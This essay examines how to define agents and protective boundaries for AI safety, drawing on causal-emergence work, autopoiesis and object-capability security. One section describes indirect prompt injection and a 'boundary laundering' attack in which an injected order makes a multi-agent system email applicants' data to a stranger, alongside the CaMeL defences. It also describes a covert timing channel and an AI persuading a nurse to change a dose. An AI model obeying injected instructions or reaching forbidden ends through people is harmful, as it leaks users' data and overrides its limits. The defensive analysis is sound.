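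To identify which level of a system contains the agents, the working draft *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026) suggests looking for the scale with the most effective information. Effective information is the number of bits the present state gives about the next state if every present state is equally likely.

Suppose a machine has four states. It moves at random among the first three and never leaves the fourth. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we lump the first three states together, the machine has two states and always stays in the one it is in, so the effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarser description is better by this standard because it leaves out the random movement.

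The draft argues that selection favours systems that control their own future, and that their Markov blankets will therefore form at the scale with the most effective information. It reports no tests of this. Even if the argument is right, selection also acts on viruses and companies, so the criterion might exclude a cup but would still include many things besides people.

### Changing what actions do

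Zarncke mentions that people often test whether something is an agent by prodding it, and he cites earlier work at DeepMind that turned this into a procedure. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count as agents those systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse may slip and end up on the wrong side. Ordinary variables describe which way the mouse sets off, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese in one trial. Each has a "mechanism" variable that describes the rule behind it. These are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and how often the cheese is on each side.

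An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the others respond. If the floor became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the opposite side, a mouse that could learn this would start walking away from the cheese. The procedure has two stages:

1. One algorithm uses the experiments to draw arrows between the mechanisms. In this example, arrows run from the iciness and the cheese's placement to the mouse's policy.
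2. Another algorithm works out which variables are decisions and which are goals. It does this by asking which arrows would remain if a variable no longer affected anything else. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring about the ice. The cheese's placement would still matter to it, so getting the cheese is the goal.

This test excludes the cup, which has no policy to adapt, and a solar panel with a fixed response to light, which would respond the same way if its electricity went nowhere. But somebody has to choose the variables first. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, commented on Kenton's forum post that the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that whether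 practical algorithms existed was almost irrelevant.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues criticised the earlier method because it requires people to label the mechanism variables by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They instead proposed a score for how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

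For a mouse that has to choose between left and right, a random guess has a 50% chance of being correct. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. The score is the average improvement in log probability:

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because their behaviour is equally predictable. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. The maximum score increases with the number and size of the decisions, so a chess program could score far higher than the mouse.

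This is a sensible way to compare how strongly systems pursue goals, but a poor way to decide whom to protect, because an unconscious patient makes no choices and would score zero. The method of MacDermott and colleagues can search for the goal, but somebody still has to pick out the possible decision variables.

Interventions are most clearly useful when we already know who the agent is. If a shopkeeper puts umbrellas in her window whenever rain is forecast, her displays will be closely correlated with wet pavement, although neither causes the other. If she chose her displays by tossing a coin, the correlation would disappear.

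*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated robots whose observations include up to 100 irrelevant numbers. The paper's program compares 80 runs of patterned movement with 80 runs of random movement, and keeps the numbers that behave differently between the two sets. In the hardest version of one reaching task, a robot trained with this filter scored 907, almost as high as one trained with the relevant numbers already identified (925). A robot trained with a filter based on mutual information scored 13.

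So intervention can reveal what observation misses, but Liu and colleagues start with a known set of actions. They also draw the boundary around whatever those actions can affect, rather than around the agent itself. For a woman on a bicycle, the boundary would include the bicycle and any pedestrian she might hit.

### What would single out a person?

None of these methods picks out people without an added criterion. Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* helps explain why by separating the task of finding entities from the task of deciding which of them are agents. Biehl finds entities by measuring whether every part of a pattern makes every other part more probable. An entity is an agent only if it also acts, perceives and pursues goals. A rule for protecting people must then specify which agents matter, and whether some things that aren't currently agents matter too.

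Self-production is an obvious candidate for the missing criterion, since people make their own bodies and cups don't. The table compares it with the other two kinds of test.

| | Could a blanket search find it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does it make its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who is awake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same woman under anaesthetic | Yes | Not at the time | Yes |
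| A chess program in training | Possibly | Yes | No |
| A cup or a solar panel | Yes | No | No |
| A yeast cell | Yes | To some extent | Yes |

Testing for self-production works better than testing for adaptation in the cases of the anaesthetised woman and the chess program, but none of the boundary-finding programs above does it. Beck and Ramstead's labels allow an object to exchange its matter, as a flame does, regardless of what replaces that matter.

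A test for self-production would need to trace where the parts come from. In the 1974 simulation, an experimenter could remove the catalyst and see whether the ring was still repaired. A biologist could feed real yeast sugar that contains a heavy form of carbon and later look for that carbon in the membrane. In both tests, the experimenter has to decide which parts to trace and then intervene.

Even a perfect test for self-production would let in far too much. It could rule out cups and solar panels, but yeast, weeds and tumours all consist of cells that make their own parts, so the test wouldn't show why a person matters more than yeast. A person's body also contains trillions of such cells, and the program would need another criterion to protect the person as a whole, even when that means letting a surgeon destroy some of the cells.

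Engineers already have a more direct way to find people. A driverless car can recognise pedestrians because its developers trained it on images in which humans had marked the people. This relies openly on human judgement about who counts as a person, and it works for someone who is unconscious or has artificial skin. Once the system knows where a person is, a blanket search might still help identify ways the outside world can affect her, including some that her protectors hadn't thought of.

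## Membranes in computer security

Programmers create the boundary between two programs, so nobody has to search data for it. Security engineers called one such boundary a membrane years before Critch and Lakin used the word, and some of the AI safety proposals cite the engineers' work.

### Holding a reference

Most computers let a program do almost anything its user can do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of Solitaire. It only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but it can also search your email for secrets to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

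In the object-capability model, which they defend, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it. The reference both picks out the thing and gives the power to use it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. To open whatever files you might name, the program needs access to all your files.
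- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` opens the two files first and gives the program only those. It could do its job with access to nothing else.

The second command follows the principle of least authority (or least privilege), which is to give each program only the access it needs for its task.

A program can get a reference to an object in four ways. It may have the reference from the start, create the object, receive the reference from its own creator, or receive it from another program that already has access to both the program and the object. Two groups of programs with no references between them can therefore never become connected. This is true only if the programming language allows no other way to get a reference. C++ does allow another way, because it lets a programmer turn an ordinary number into a reference.

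### One switch for every reference

References are permanent, which is a problem if you want to share something for only a week. The computer scientist Mark Miller describes two solutions in his thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). The simpler one, called a caretaker, dates from 1974. It is a small program that forwards messages to the real object as long as a switch is on. But a caretaker may forward an answer that contains a direct reference to something behind it, and turning the switch off doesn't disable that reference.

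A membrane fixes this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction. Anything a program obtains through a wrapper is also wrapped, and one switch controls all the wrappers.

Suppose a photo album program shares a folder with a printing program from another company.

| Step | What happens | What the printing program gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The album puts a membrane around the folder and shares the wrapper | A wrapped folder |
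| 2 | The printing program requests the file "beach" | A wrapped file |
| 3 | It reads the file | An unwrapped copy of the picture |
| 4 | It gives the folder a notifier to call when new files arrive, and the folder later uses it to send "sunset" | Another wrapped file |
| 5 | The album turns off the switch | Nothing, and all its wrappers stop working |

With only a caretaker, the printing program would have received direct references to "beach" and "sunset", and could have kept opening both files after step 5. A caretaker is safe only if the folder never gives out direct references. The membrane cuts the connection even if the folder and the printing program are both written to preserve it.

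The switch can't take back the copy from step 3. Miller's code lets plain data through without a wrapper because data "provides only irrevocable knowledge".

### A boundary without an inside

This membrane is a conventional interface. The album's designers chose to put it between the folder and the printing program, and they could give a backup program direct access to the same folder. They also set the rules that the machine enforces. The current rules permit a crossing whenever the switch is on, but the designers could add one that lets the printing program read files and not delete them.

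The folder doesn't have to be an agent, and it does nothing to maintain the membrane. The membrane grows because each wrapper makes new wrappers as references cross. This is a little like the self-repairing ring in the 1974 simulation of autopoiesis, except that the catalyst inside that ring made its links, while the folder makes no wrappers. The membrane also doesn't need to be a Markov blanket, because the printing program can read everything in the folder while the membrane works perfectly.

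Programmers took the idea from cells. In *Mass Proxy Revocation*, a set of slides for JavaScript programmers, Vincent presents the cell as the first model of a membrane but says that "understanding biology isn't necessary". He prefers a geometric model in which each group of objects has its own plane and the wrappers link the planes. This model allows any number of groups, and he points out that the distinction between inside and outside then disappears. Critch's definition depends on that distinction because it includes viscera that the membrane protects.

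### Leaks that break no rule

Miller and Shapiro say in a footnote that they ignore covert and side channels because their paper is about models rather than actual machines. On an actual machine, programs can affect each other without exchanging references.

Suppose the printing program finds a four-digit PIN in one of the photographs. A game by the same company runs on the same processor, and neither program has a reference to the other. The printing program keeps the processor busy for a second to send a 1 and pauses for a second to send a 0. The game repeatedly times a small calculation, which takes three milliseconds when the processor is busy and two when it isn't. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so 14 bits are enough to identify one, and sending them takes 14 seconds. Turning off the membrane's switch wouldn't stop this, because the signal doesn't travel through a reference.

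A deliberate leak like this is called a covert channel, and an accidental one is called a side channel. For example, the time a program takes to reject a password may reveal how many letters were right.

To rule out such leaks, we need a condition on information flow. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined one called non-interference. A group of users, G, doesn't interfere with another group if nothing G does affects what the other group sees. More exactly, take any sequence of commands, w, and delete all the commands that came from G. For every user u in the other group, the result must satisfy

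output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands.

In the example, the printing program is G and the game is u. If the game's output includes only the answers to its calculations, deleting the printing program's commands doesn't change that output, and the system passes. If the output also includes how long each answer took, deleting the commands changes some of the threes to twos, and the system fails. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may get information by means outside the system, but they don't try to describe those means.

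Zero exfiltration, in Critch's sense, means that no information leaves the inside except through the boundary. This is weaker than non-interference in one respect, because it allows any amount of influence through actions such as speech. John Rushby's 1992 report, *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, extended non-interference to policies that allow information to flow only by particular routes. For example, a policy could let secret messages reach the network only through an encryption program. Such policies are closer to what Critch wants than the original non-interference is.

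Non-interference is stricter than Critch's measures because it covers every possible sequence of commands and uses no probabilities. A system fails if any sequence would expose a leak, even one nobody has tried. Critch's measures can miss such a leak, as they did with the coin that always landed heads. But non-interference doesn't measure the size of a leak. A system that leaks one bit a year fails, and so does one that publishes everything, although their exfiltration values differ.

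Both conditions depend on how the modeller describes the system. If the modeller counts processor load as one of the printing program's actions, the PIN leaves through the boundary, so exfiltration is zero.

Goguen and Meseguer also thought the policy had to come from outside the mathematics. They recommended finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally as a policy, modelling the system and then proving that the model satisfies the policy. Only the proof is purely mathematical. A hospital and a newspaper could run identical computers but count different flows of information as leaks.

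### What the AI safety proposals borrow

Allison Duettmann connected the two fields in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (2023). With Miller and Christine Peterson, she treats AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between people and AI systems. She compares least authority to giving a courier a parcel but not your house keys. The worst the courier can do is lose or damage the parcel.

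Duettmann also finds something like consent in object-capability programs. One object can't read or change another's contents directly but can only send a request, and the receiving object's own code determines the response. This form of consent is as minimal as that of Critch's paramecia and equally vulnerable to swindlers. Duettmann leaves open how to extend Critch's mathematics to boundary protocols such as verbal consent and an administrator's login.

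Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* also cites object capabilities and least privilege, as related to its proposal that only the processes that need a resource should have the keys to it. This is sensible advice for a power station, whose engineers can list the processes and what each one needs, but it doesn't tell us how to write such a list for a person.

A longer version of Duettmann's argument, *Uphold Voluntarism Digital Defense*, is more cautious about the comparison, warning that "reasoning by analogy is fraught with peril". It says that a strong enough force can break any physical wall, while perfect boundaries are easy to build in software. Attacks differ too, since a burglar has to spend time on each house, but working malware can hit another million computers with very little extra effort.

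### Keeping injected instructions away from an agent

AI agents have made these old ideas useful again. An agent that reads email or web pages may come across text an attacker wrote to give it orders, such as "Forward this inbox to the following address", an attack called indirect prompt injection. The agent already has permission to send email, so the attacker doesn't need to get past any access check. Training the agent to ignore such text helps, but *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that this defence works inside the same reasoning the attacker is trying to influence.

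CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the defence outside the model. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a messaging service.

1. A planning model sees the manager's request but none of the data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
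2. A second model reads the records and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It can check each use of a tool against rules before allowing it.

If a record contains an instruction to email the data to a stranger, it may cause the second model to write an odd summary. But the program is already written, and it has no step for sending email.

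The interpreter also labels each value with what CaMeL calls capabilities, which are different from Miller's references. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where the value came from and who may read it. *Flowsh* (2026) gives a standard rule for combining such labels. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Unlike Miller's membrane, the labels therefore keep track of copied data, but only while the data stay inside the system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) accordingly lists CaMeL under information-flow control.

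CaMeL was designed for one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a way around it when several agents work together. They gave the task about job applicants to three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treats the coordinator's instructions as a trusted request, so its planning model read the attacker's order and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

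The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. Five models were tested on 949 attacks each, and the loss of usefulness was measured on 112 professional tasks with no attacks.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks lost, all five models | Tasks lost, two strongest models |
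|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | About 14 points |

The results are good evidence that the separation works, because every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL involved laundering and none got past multi-CaMeL. But the experiments used no rules about who may receive which data, so they tested only whether an attacker could add new actions. An attacker could still corrupt the summary or influence which of the program's existing steps the agent takes.

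The loss of 14 tasks in every 100 is also large. It arises partly because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. "Do the jobs on the list my boss emailed me" is especially difficult, because the list is untrusted text that has to become instructions. Other designs may lose fewer tasks. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each action just before it happens and reports a loss of at most three points, although on different tests.

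### People have no reference monitor

All these designs rely on a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to access a resource and that no program can bypass. The human body has no such component. The immune system comes closest, but it often responds only after an infection has begun and sometimes attacks the body itself.

There is no agreed list of permitted inputs either. A commenter on Lakin's essay asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, given that the cell lets it in, and whether taking in nutrients does too. The commenter couldn't distinguish the two cases without mentioning preferences. Security engineers would recognise the virus case as a version of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. They deal with this problem by specifying in advance what each request authorises, but nobody has done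 so for a cell. A biologist who says that the virus harms the cell and sugar feeds it is judging the crossings by their effects.

A list for minds would be harder still to write. News of her father's death may upset a woman more than any advertisement, but she would want to be told. CaMeL avoids the problem by never letting its planning model read untrusted text, but a person can't plan her life without reading and hearing what other people say. Davidad's suggestion of forbidding superhuman AI systems to communicate with people is a similar quarantine. It would prevent far more than 14 tasks in 100, since nobody could ask such a system a question.

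Revocation also works differently for people. A patient can withdraw her consent, but that doesn't physically stop the surgeon, and stopping halfway through an operation could kill her. The album's problem with copied data applies here too, because she can't make anyone forget what she told them.

Putting the monitor on the AI system's side is more practical. If a system has no reference to a hospital's drug pumps, it can't change a dose directly, and engineers can enforce this without working out where any patient's boundary lies. But Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. A program with no permission to read a file can still learn its contents if another program sends it copies. Similarly, an AI system with no access to the pumps might persuade a nurse to change the dose.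 To limit its authority, the designers would have to predict how everyone it talks to will behave, and they can't predict a nurse's behavior as they can that of a caretaker program a few lines long.

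## What the biological words add and what they hide

Programmers borrowed the word "membrane" from cell biology but used little of the biology. Critch and Lakin rely on it more. Critch considered calling his series "membranes", but kept "boundaries" because it brings social norms to mind. *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* prefers "membrane" because it avoids that association. Whether the biological word is an improvement depends on what cells do.

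### Adjustable openings

When sugar is scarce, a yeast cell fills its membrane with transporter proteins that bind sugar tightly. When sugar becomes plentiful, the cell takes those transporters back in, breaks them down and relies on others that bind sugar more loosely. So the membrane lets only some things through, and the cell keeps rebuilding it to suit the conditions. A commenter on Critch's first essay wrote more generally that boundaries typically need holes to be useful.

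Suppose an AI assistant deletes every message that a woman's friends send her. Infiltration is zero, because nothing has bypassed her senses, but she has lost touch with her friends. Anyone who thinks of a boundary as a wall, or looks only at infiltration, will miss this harm. A rule modelled on the cell would also protect her control over what comes in. The biology adds this protection, but she doesn't need to have made the boundary herself to have that control, just as a tenant can decide whom to let in through a door that her landlord fitted.

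### When cells open to each other

Critch compares people to embryo cells to look for clues about when people should let others change their preferences. He thinks beliefs and preferences slosh around between people who spend time together. Embryo cells are sloshy too, yet they build a body. He recommends the work of the biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells coordinate.

Much of Levin's work concerns gap junctions, protein channels that let ions and other small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell into the inside of its neighbour. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* contrasts this with an ordinary chemical signal, which is recognisably external because it arrives at a receptor on the cell's surface. If an injured cell produces a burst of calcium that spreads through gap junctions, nothing about the calcium shows where it came from, so the neighbour responds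 as if the injury were its own. Levin thinks losing the distinction between a cell's own signals and its neighbour's helps many cells act as one larger self.

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow most of their bodies. If you cut off a planarian's head and tail, the front wound normally grows a head and the back wound a tail. In an experiment reported in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, Oviedo and colleagues briefly blocked the gap junctions with a drug, and worms grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues, the pieces still grew two heads.

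*Innexins* reports that reducing the activity of genes for the worm's gap-junction proteins also produced two-headed worms, which is evidence that the drug, octanol, worked by blocking gap junctions. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes a second flatworm species, whose fragments regrew heads shaped like those of other species after octanol treatment. The drug was undetectable after a few hours of rinsing and had not altered the worms' genetic sequences.

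Together these results are good evidence that briefly interrupting communication between cells can have a lasting effect on what they build. They don't show when cells ought to open up. A two-headed worm is alive and can regenerate, so calling it a mistake requires a standard, such as what worms of that species normally look like. A similar standard for people would favour whatever preferences are typical.

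Even among cells, more openness isn't always better. *Nanotechnology and Cancer Bioelectricity* calls the findings on gap junctions in cancer contradictory. In one line of cancer cells, a lack of gap junctions was associated with more spreading, but junctions between cancer cells and astrocytes, a type of brain cell, helped cancer spread in the brain.

People also have reasons to stay separate that a worm's cells lack. The cells share nearly all their genes and usually live or die together. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* argues that properly coupled cells are as selfish as before, but cooperate because the self they are committed to has grown. They can't hide information from one another. If people couldn't either, they couldn't hold a secret ballot or keep a religious doubt to themselves.

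Gap junctions are an odd model for respecting boundaries, as Critch's formula shows. Suppose one cell fires at random half the time, and its neighbour copies it one step later through a gap junction. If we treat the neighbour's surface receptors as its passive boundary, the signal bypasses that boundary, and infiltration is 1 bit at every step. If we draw one boundary around both cells, infiltration is zero. A biologist could say the cells have formed a larger unit, while someone using Lakin's measure would say one is constantly piercing the other. An AI system that could give a person thoughts she couldn't tell from her own would put her in the neighbour's position, and most people would want a rule against that.

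Gap junctions give Critch an analogy, and perhaps some hypotheses to test. For example, a group that cuts a new member off from her family for a few weeks might change her in ways that last after contact resumes. But we would have to study people to find out whether this happens, and then decide separately whether anyone had wronged her.

### The virus and the cholesterol

Some common-cold viruses make it especially hard to say why a virus violates a cell's boundary and a nutrient doesn't, because they enter human cells through a receptor that the cells use to take up cholesterol. The normal process has four steps:

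1. A particle carrying cholesterol in the blood binds to the receptor on the cell's surface.
2. The membrane around the receptor folds inwards and pinches off, which leaves the particle in a small bubble inside the cell.
3. Pumps make the bubble acidic, and the receptor releases the particle.
4. The cell digests the particle and uses the cholesterol, partly to build more membrane.

The virus gets in by the same first three steps. But the acid also makes its shell open, and its genetic material, a strand of RNA, passes through the wall of the bubble. The cell's machinery then makes viral proteins from the RNA. One of them cuts up a component that the cell needs to make most of its own proteins, so production shifts from the cell's proteins to the virus's.

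If the surface receptors are the passive boundary, neither the virus nor the cholesterol adds to infiltration. A defender of the information measure could distinguish the two by moving the boundary to the wall of the bubble, since the virus gets through that wall on its own and the cholesterol leaves through the cell's transporters. But that boundary would also count an mRNA vaccine as a breach, because the vaccine's particles enter cells in bubbles and release RNA through the wall.

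| What enters | How it leaves the bubble | What the cell makes next |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | By the cell's own transporters | More of itself |
| mRNA vaccine | RNA gets through the wall | Itself, plus one viral protein for a short time |
| Common-cold virus | RNA gets through the wall | Mostly parts for new viruses |

The last column shows what sets the virus apart. Davidad's measure can detect some of this difference, because a model of a healthy cell will predict an infected one badly. But the model will also badly predict a cell that is developing into a neuron, which is part of normal growth. And since infections are common, a model fitted to a large sample of real cells might predict infected cells well. An account based on self-production describes the difference directly. A cell that has taken in cholesterol continues to make itself, whereas an infected cell increasingly makes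 something else, as a car factory does.

### The case for protecting self-production

This suggests a different basis for the membrane proposals. An AI system could protect anything that produces itself, and count as harm whatever stops that thing from producing itself.

Such a rule would supply the premise about organisms that Bruineberg and colleagues found missing from Markov blankets. Maturana and Varela, in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), say that an observer sets the boundaries of a car by deciding what counts as its inputs and outputs, but that a living system specifies its own boundaries by producing itself. Self-production also shows which side of the boundary to protect, because a woman's body makes her skin, while the rest of the universe does nothing to maintain its boundary with her.

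Self-production also helps distinguish harm from change. According to Maturana and Varela, a living system can change profoundly while keeping its organisation, and disintegrates only when a disturbance exceeds what it can compensate for. Any model fitted to a deaf man's earlier life will fail to predict him after he gets a hearing implant, but his body goes on producing itself as before. By this standard, the implant has changed him without harming him. We can judge this without knowing his preferences or what is typical of other people, as Lakin hoped membranes would allow.

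The most ambitious part of the argument tries to explain why the inside of a boundary matters at all. A yeast cell has to keep working in order to exist, so conditions can be good or bad for it even if it feels nothing, while a pebble is little affected by what happens to it. On this view, self-production would pick out things that can be harmed, whereas low infiltration picks out anything with a boundary that keeps out enough outside influence.

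Maturana and Varela would not accept all of this. They describe living systems as purposeless, and say that purposes belong to an observer's description. But they did draw a moral conclusion from their theory. They thought people had misused evolutionary biology to justify sacrificing individuals for the species or the state. Since biological phenomena depend on individuals, they wrote, "Biologically the individuals are not dispensable." This is a good reply to that misuse of biology, but it doesn't establish that every individual deserves protection, since the same reasoning would apply to every bacterium.

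### Where self-production gives the wrong answer

Cancer cells are also alive, and they pass the test of self-production. Doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, and their descendants are still growing in laboratories, making their own membranes and proteins. Researchers' obligations are to Lacks and her family, and don't depend on how well the cells produce themselves.

Levin's *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes cancer as a change in the boundary of the self, which happens when the mechanisms that bind cells to a common plan fail. The tumour and the patient both still produce themselves, so a rule that protects whatever produces itself gives an AI system no reason to favour the patient.

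A person on dialysis poses the opposite problem, because a machine cleans her blood. Maturana and Varela say that if a system regulates itself through a loop that passes through its environment, we are describing a larger system that includes the loop. On a strict reading, the system that regulates her blood is the woman and a factory-made machine. A more lenient reader could treat the machine as part of her surroundings, like food. A nurse doesn't have to settle this question before asking for her consent, and an AI system shouldn't have to either.

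Self-production also misses many ordinary wrongs. In *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*, Lakin distinguishes actions that violate a boundary from actions that destroy it:

| Violates the boundary | Destroys it |
|---|---|
| Injecting harmless salt water into someone's arm | Injecting deadly poison |
| Stealing an object from someone's house | Burning the house down |
| Entering a closed country illegally | Invading it and overthrowing the government |

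Lakin thinks preventing the second kind is more important. Self-production explains why poison is worse than salt water, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the salt water, because the victim's body goes on making itself. It can't explain the other two rows, since a house doesn't produce itself and a country may not. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with fraud and eavesdropping, which rarely interfere with the victim's metabolism.

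Another problem is that a rule triggered only when self-production fails can act too late. HIV, for example, can insert its genes into a cell's DNA and stay inactive for years while the cell goes on producing itself. To treat the dormant virus as a threat, we need to predict what it will do.

### Cars on a highway

Critch once used the word "autopoietic" himself, in a discussion of how an AI system should know when it has done enough. He suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system working. His examples are enough food for a person, enough money for a business, and enough repairs on a highway to avoid damaging the cars and the people in them. He adds in brackets that "here the cars and people are autopoietic".

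Calling a car autopoietic contradicts the meaning of the word. Maturana and Varela used a car as their example of a machine that is not autopoietic, because its parts come from processes that don't depend on the car or its operation. An ordinary car doesn't perpetuate itself even in the weaker sense of clause (d) in Critch's definition, which may be all Critch meant. Its owner fills the tank and books the repairs, so at most the owner and the car together form a system that keeps itself going.

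The mistake matters because what counts as "enough" depends on different things for a body and for a car. How much food a woman needs to stay alive depends mostly on her body, but how much wear from the road is acceptable for her car depends on what she uses it for and who pays for new tyres. The owners of a vintage sports car and an old farm truck will disagree about which potholes need filling, and calling the vehicles autopoietic wrongly suggests that some fact about them could settle the disagreement.

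Kulveit had objected five months earlier that Critch's first essay ignored this literature, so Critch had a reason to look at it. Critch had a fair defence, since he was writing about utility theory, but it didn't address what he could have learned from the older work.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* compares Critch's definition with related ideas. It discusses Friston at some length but not Maturana and Varela. To address their contrast between cells and cars, Critch would have had to decide whether a living system has to make its own parts.

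His later wording suggests that he would have said no. Critch (2023) wrote that he just means by boundaries the "approximate causal separation" of regions in a physical space or an abstract one, such as cyberspace. He repeated his list of examples, from cell membranes to national borders. This definition no longer depends on biology, since cars and pebbles also fit it.

### Can a society produce itself?

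Critch wants to protect groups as well as individuals, so it matters whether a firm or a state can be autopoietic. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela say they "do not fully agree" about human societies and postpone the discussion. They knew the stakes, having just described how people used ideas about evolution to defend discrimination.

Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer*, a newsletter on autopoiesis, explains how Maturana's and Varela's views diverged. In the 1970s, Maturana thought autopoiesis might also apply outside biology. Varela insisted that social systems can never be autopoietic. He thought it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components, and pointed out that animal societies have no boundary in space like a cell's.

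A company illustrates Varela's objection. It may train its staff and write its own rules, but it doesn't produce the people it hires or the desks it buys. A state comes a little closer to producing its own components, because it prints its own passports and educates many of its future officials, but its most important components are people, who produce themselves.

According to Whitaker, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this objection by replacing people with acts of communication as the components, and later extended the idea to law. A judgment relies on earlier judgments and later ones rely on it, so a legal system can be said to produce its own parts. Whitaker is sceptical, partly because Luhmann's version leaves out the people whose self-production the theory was about.

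Luhmann's version would be dangerous for an AI system to protect. If a legal system consists of communications, AI systems could keep it going by writing contracts, suing one another and issuing judgments, and it would still pass the test of self-production even if no human being ever took part again.

Varela offered a less demanding category that may suit Critch better. He called a system autonomous if its interactions keep regenerating the network of interactions that produced them and mark the system off from its background. It doesn't have to produce its own components. A club might qualify if its members elect a committee that admits new members, who then elect the next committee. A country or a criminal gang might also qualify, so we can't use autonomy to decide which groups deserve protection.

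By 1987, Maturana and Varela had reached a compromise. Whitaker reports that they treated societies as similar to organisms, with the important difference that a human society gives its members the most autonomy and an organism gives its cells the least. This difference is another reason not to take gap junctions as a guide for people. When a hand forms in the womb, the cells between the fingers die, which is good for the hand, but a state that treated its citizens like those cells would be a tyranny.

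Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, explains that an observer can describe a self-producing system as having a function in a larger one without denying that it produces itself. For example, a woman who makes cars on a production line is a component of the factory, but she is also a living body that produces itself. Somebody who describes her only as a component will see her as replaceable. An AI system that protected companies as living systems might make that mistake whenever her company would do better without her.

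### Before birth and near death

One reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* wondered whether a baby's boundaries might be complete at age 10, 15 or 20. It is just as hard to say when they begin, because each of the three concepts gives a different starting point.

If self-production is what counts, a fertilised egg already has a boundary, because it maintains its own membrane. Maturana and Varela say that a living system is a complete unity at every moment of its development, and deny that an embryo is an incomplete version of an adult. But an embryo can still split into twins for about the first two weeks. One fertilised egg may therefore become two people, so its boundary can't simply be the boundary of the person who is born.

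Information flow gives a less definite answer. We could draw a blanket around the fetus, with food, oxygen and drugs arriving through the placenta, or around the pregnant woman, with the fetus inside. Both blankets might have low infiltration. A surgeon who operates on the fetus with the woman's consent crosses both boundaries, and we can't tell whose decision should prevail by counting the bits that cross them.

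Laws do give definite answers, but they differ from place to place and change when parliaments vote. People also gain legal control in stages. In many countries, a teenager can agree to medical treatment before she can vote or sell a house. This fits the reader's sense that boundaries arrive gradually, although she already had boundaries such as her skin, and what grows in those years is mostly her authority to open them.

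The concepts again lead to different conclusions at the end of life. For Maturana and Varela, death is the loss of autopoiesis. A woman whose brain has permanently stopped working may still have a beating heart because a ventilator supplies oxygen. Her body can heal a wound, and in a few cases a body in this state has carried a pregnancy for weeks. She is legally dead in many countries, but by the test of self-production she seems to be alive, with the same doubt about the machine as for the dialysis patient.

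A man with advanced dementia may lose the ability to manage money, then to recognise his daughter, then to agree to an injection, while his body goes on renewing itself. If his boundary depended on his making decisions, as clause (d) of Critch's definition suggests, it would weaken when he was easiest to exploit. People usually give the decisions to someone else, such as a guardian, and follow instructions he wrote while he still could.

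Some of those instructions still apply after the person has died. A will takes effect only then, and it determines who may enter her house and read her letters, even though she no longer has a metabolism to protect or an interior for information to reach.
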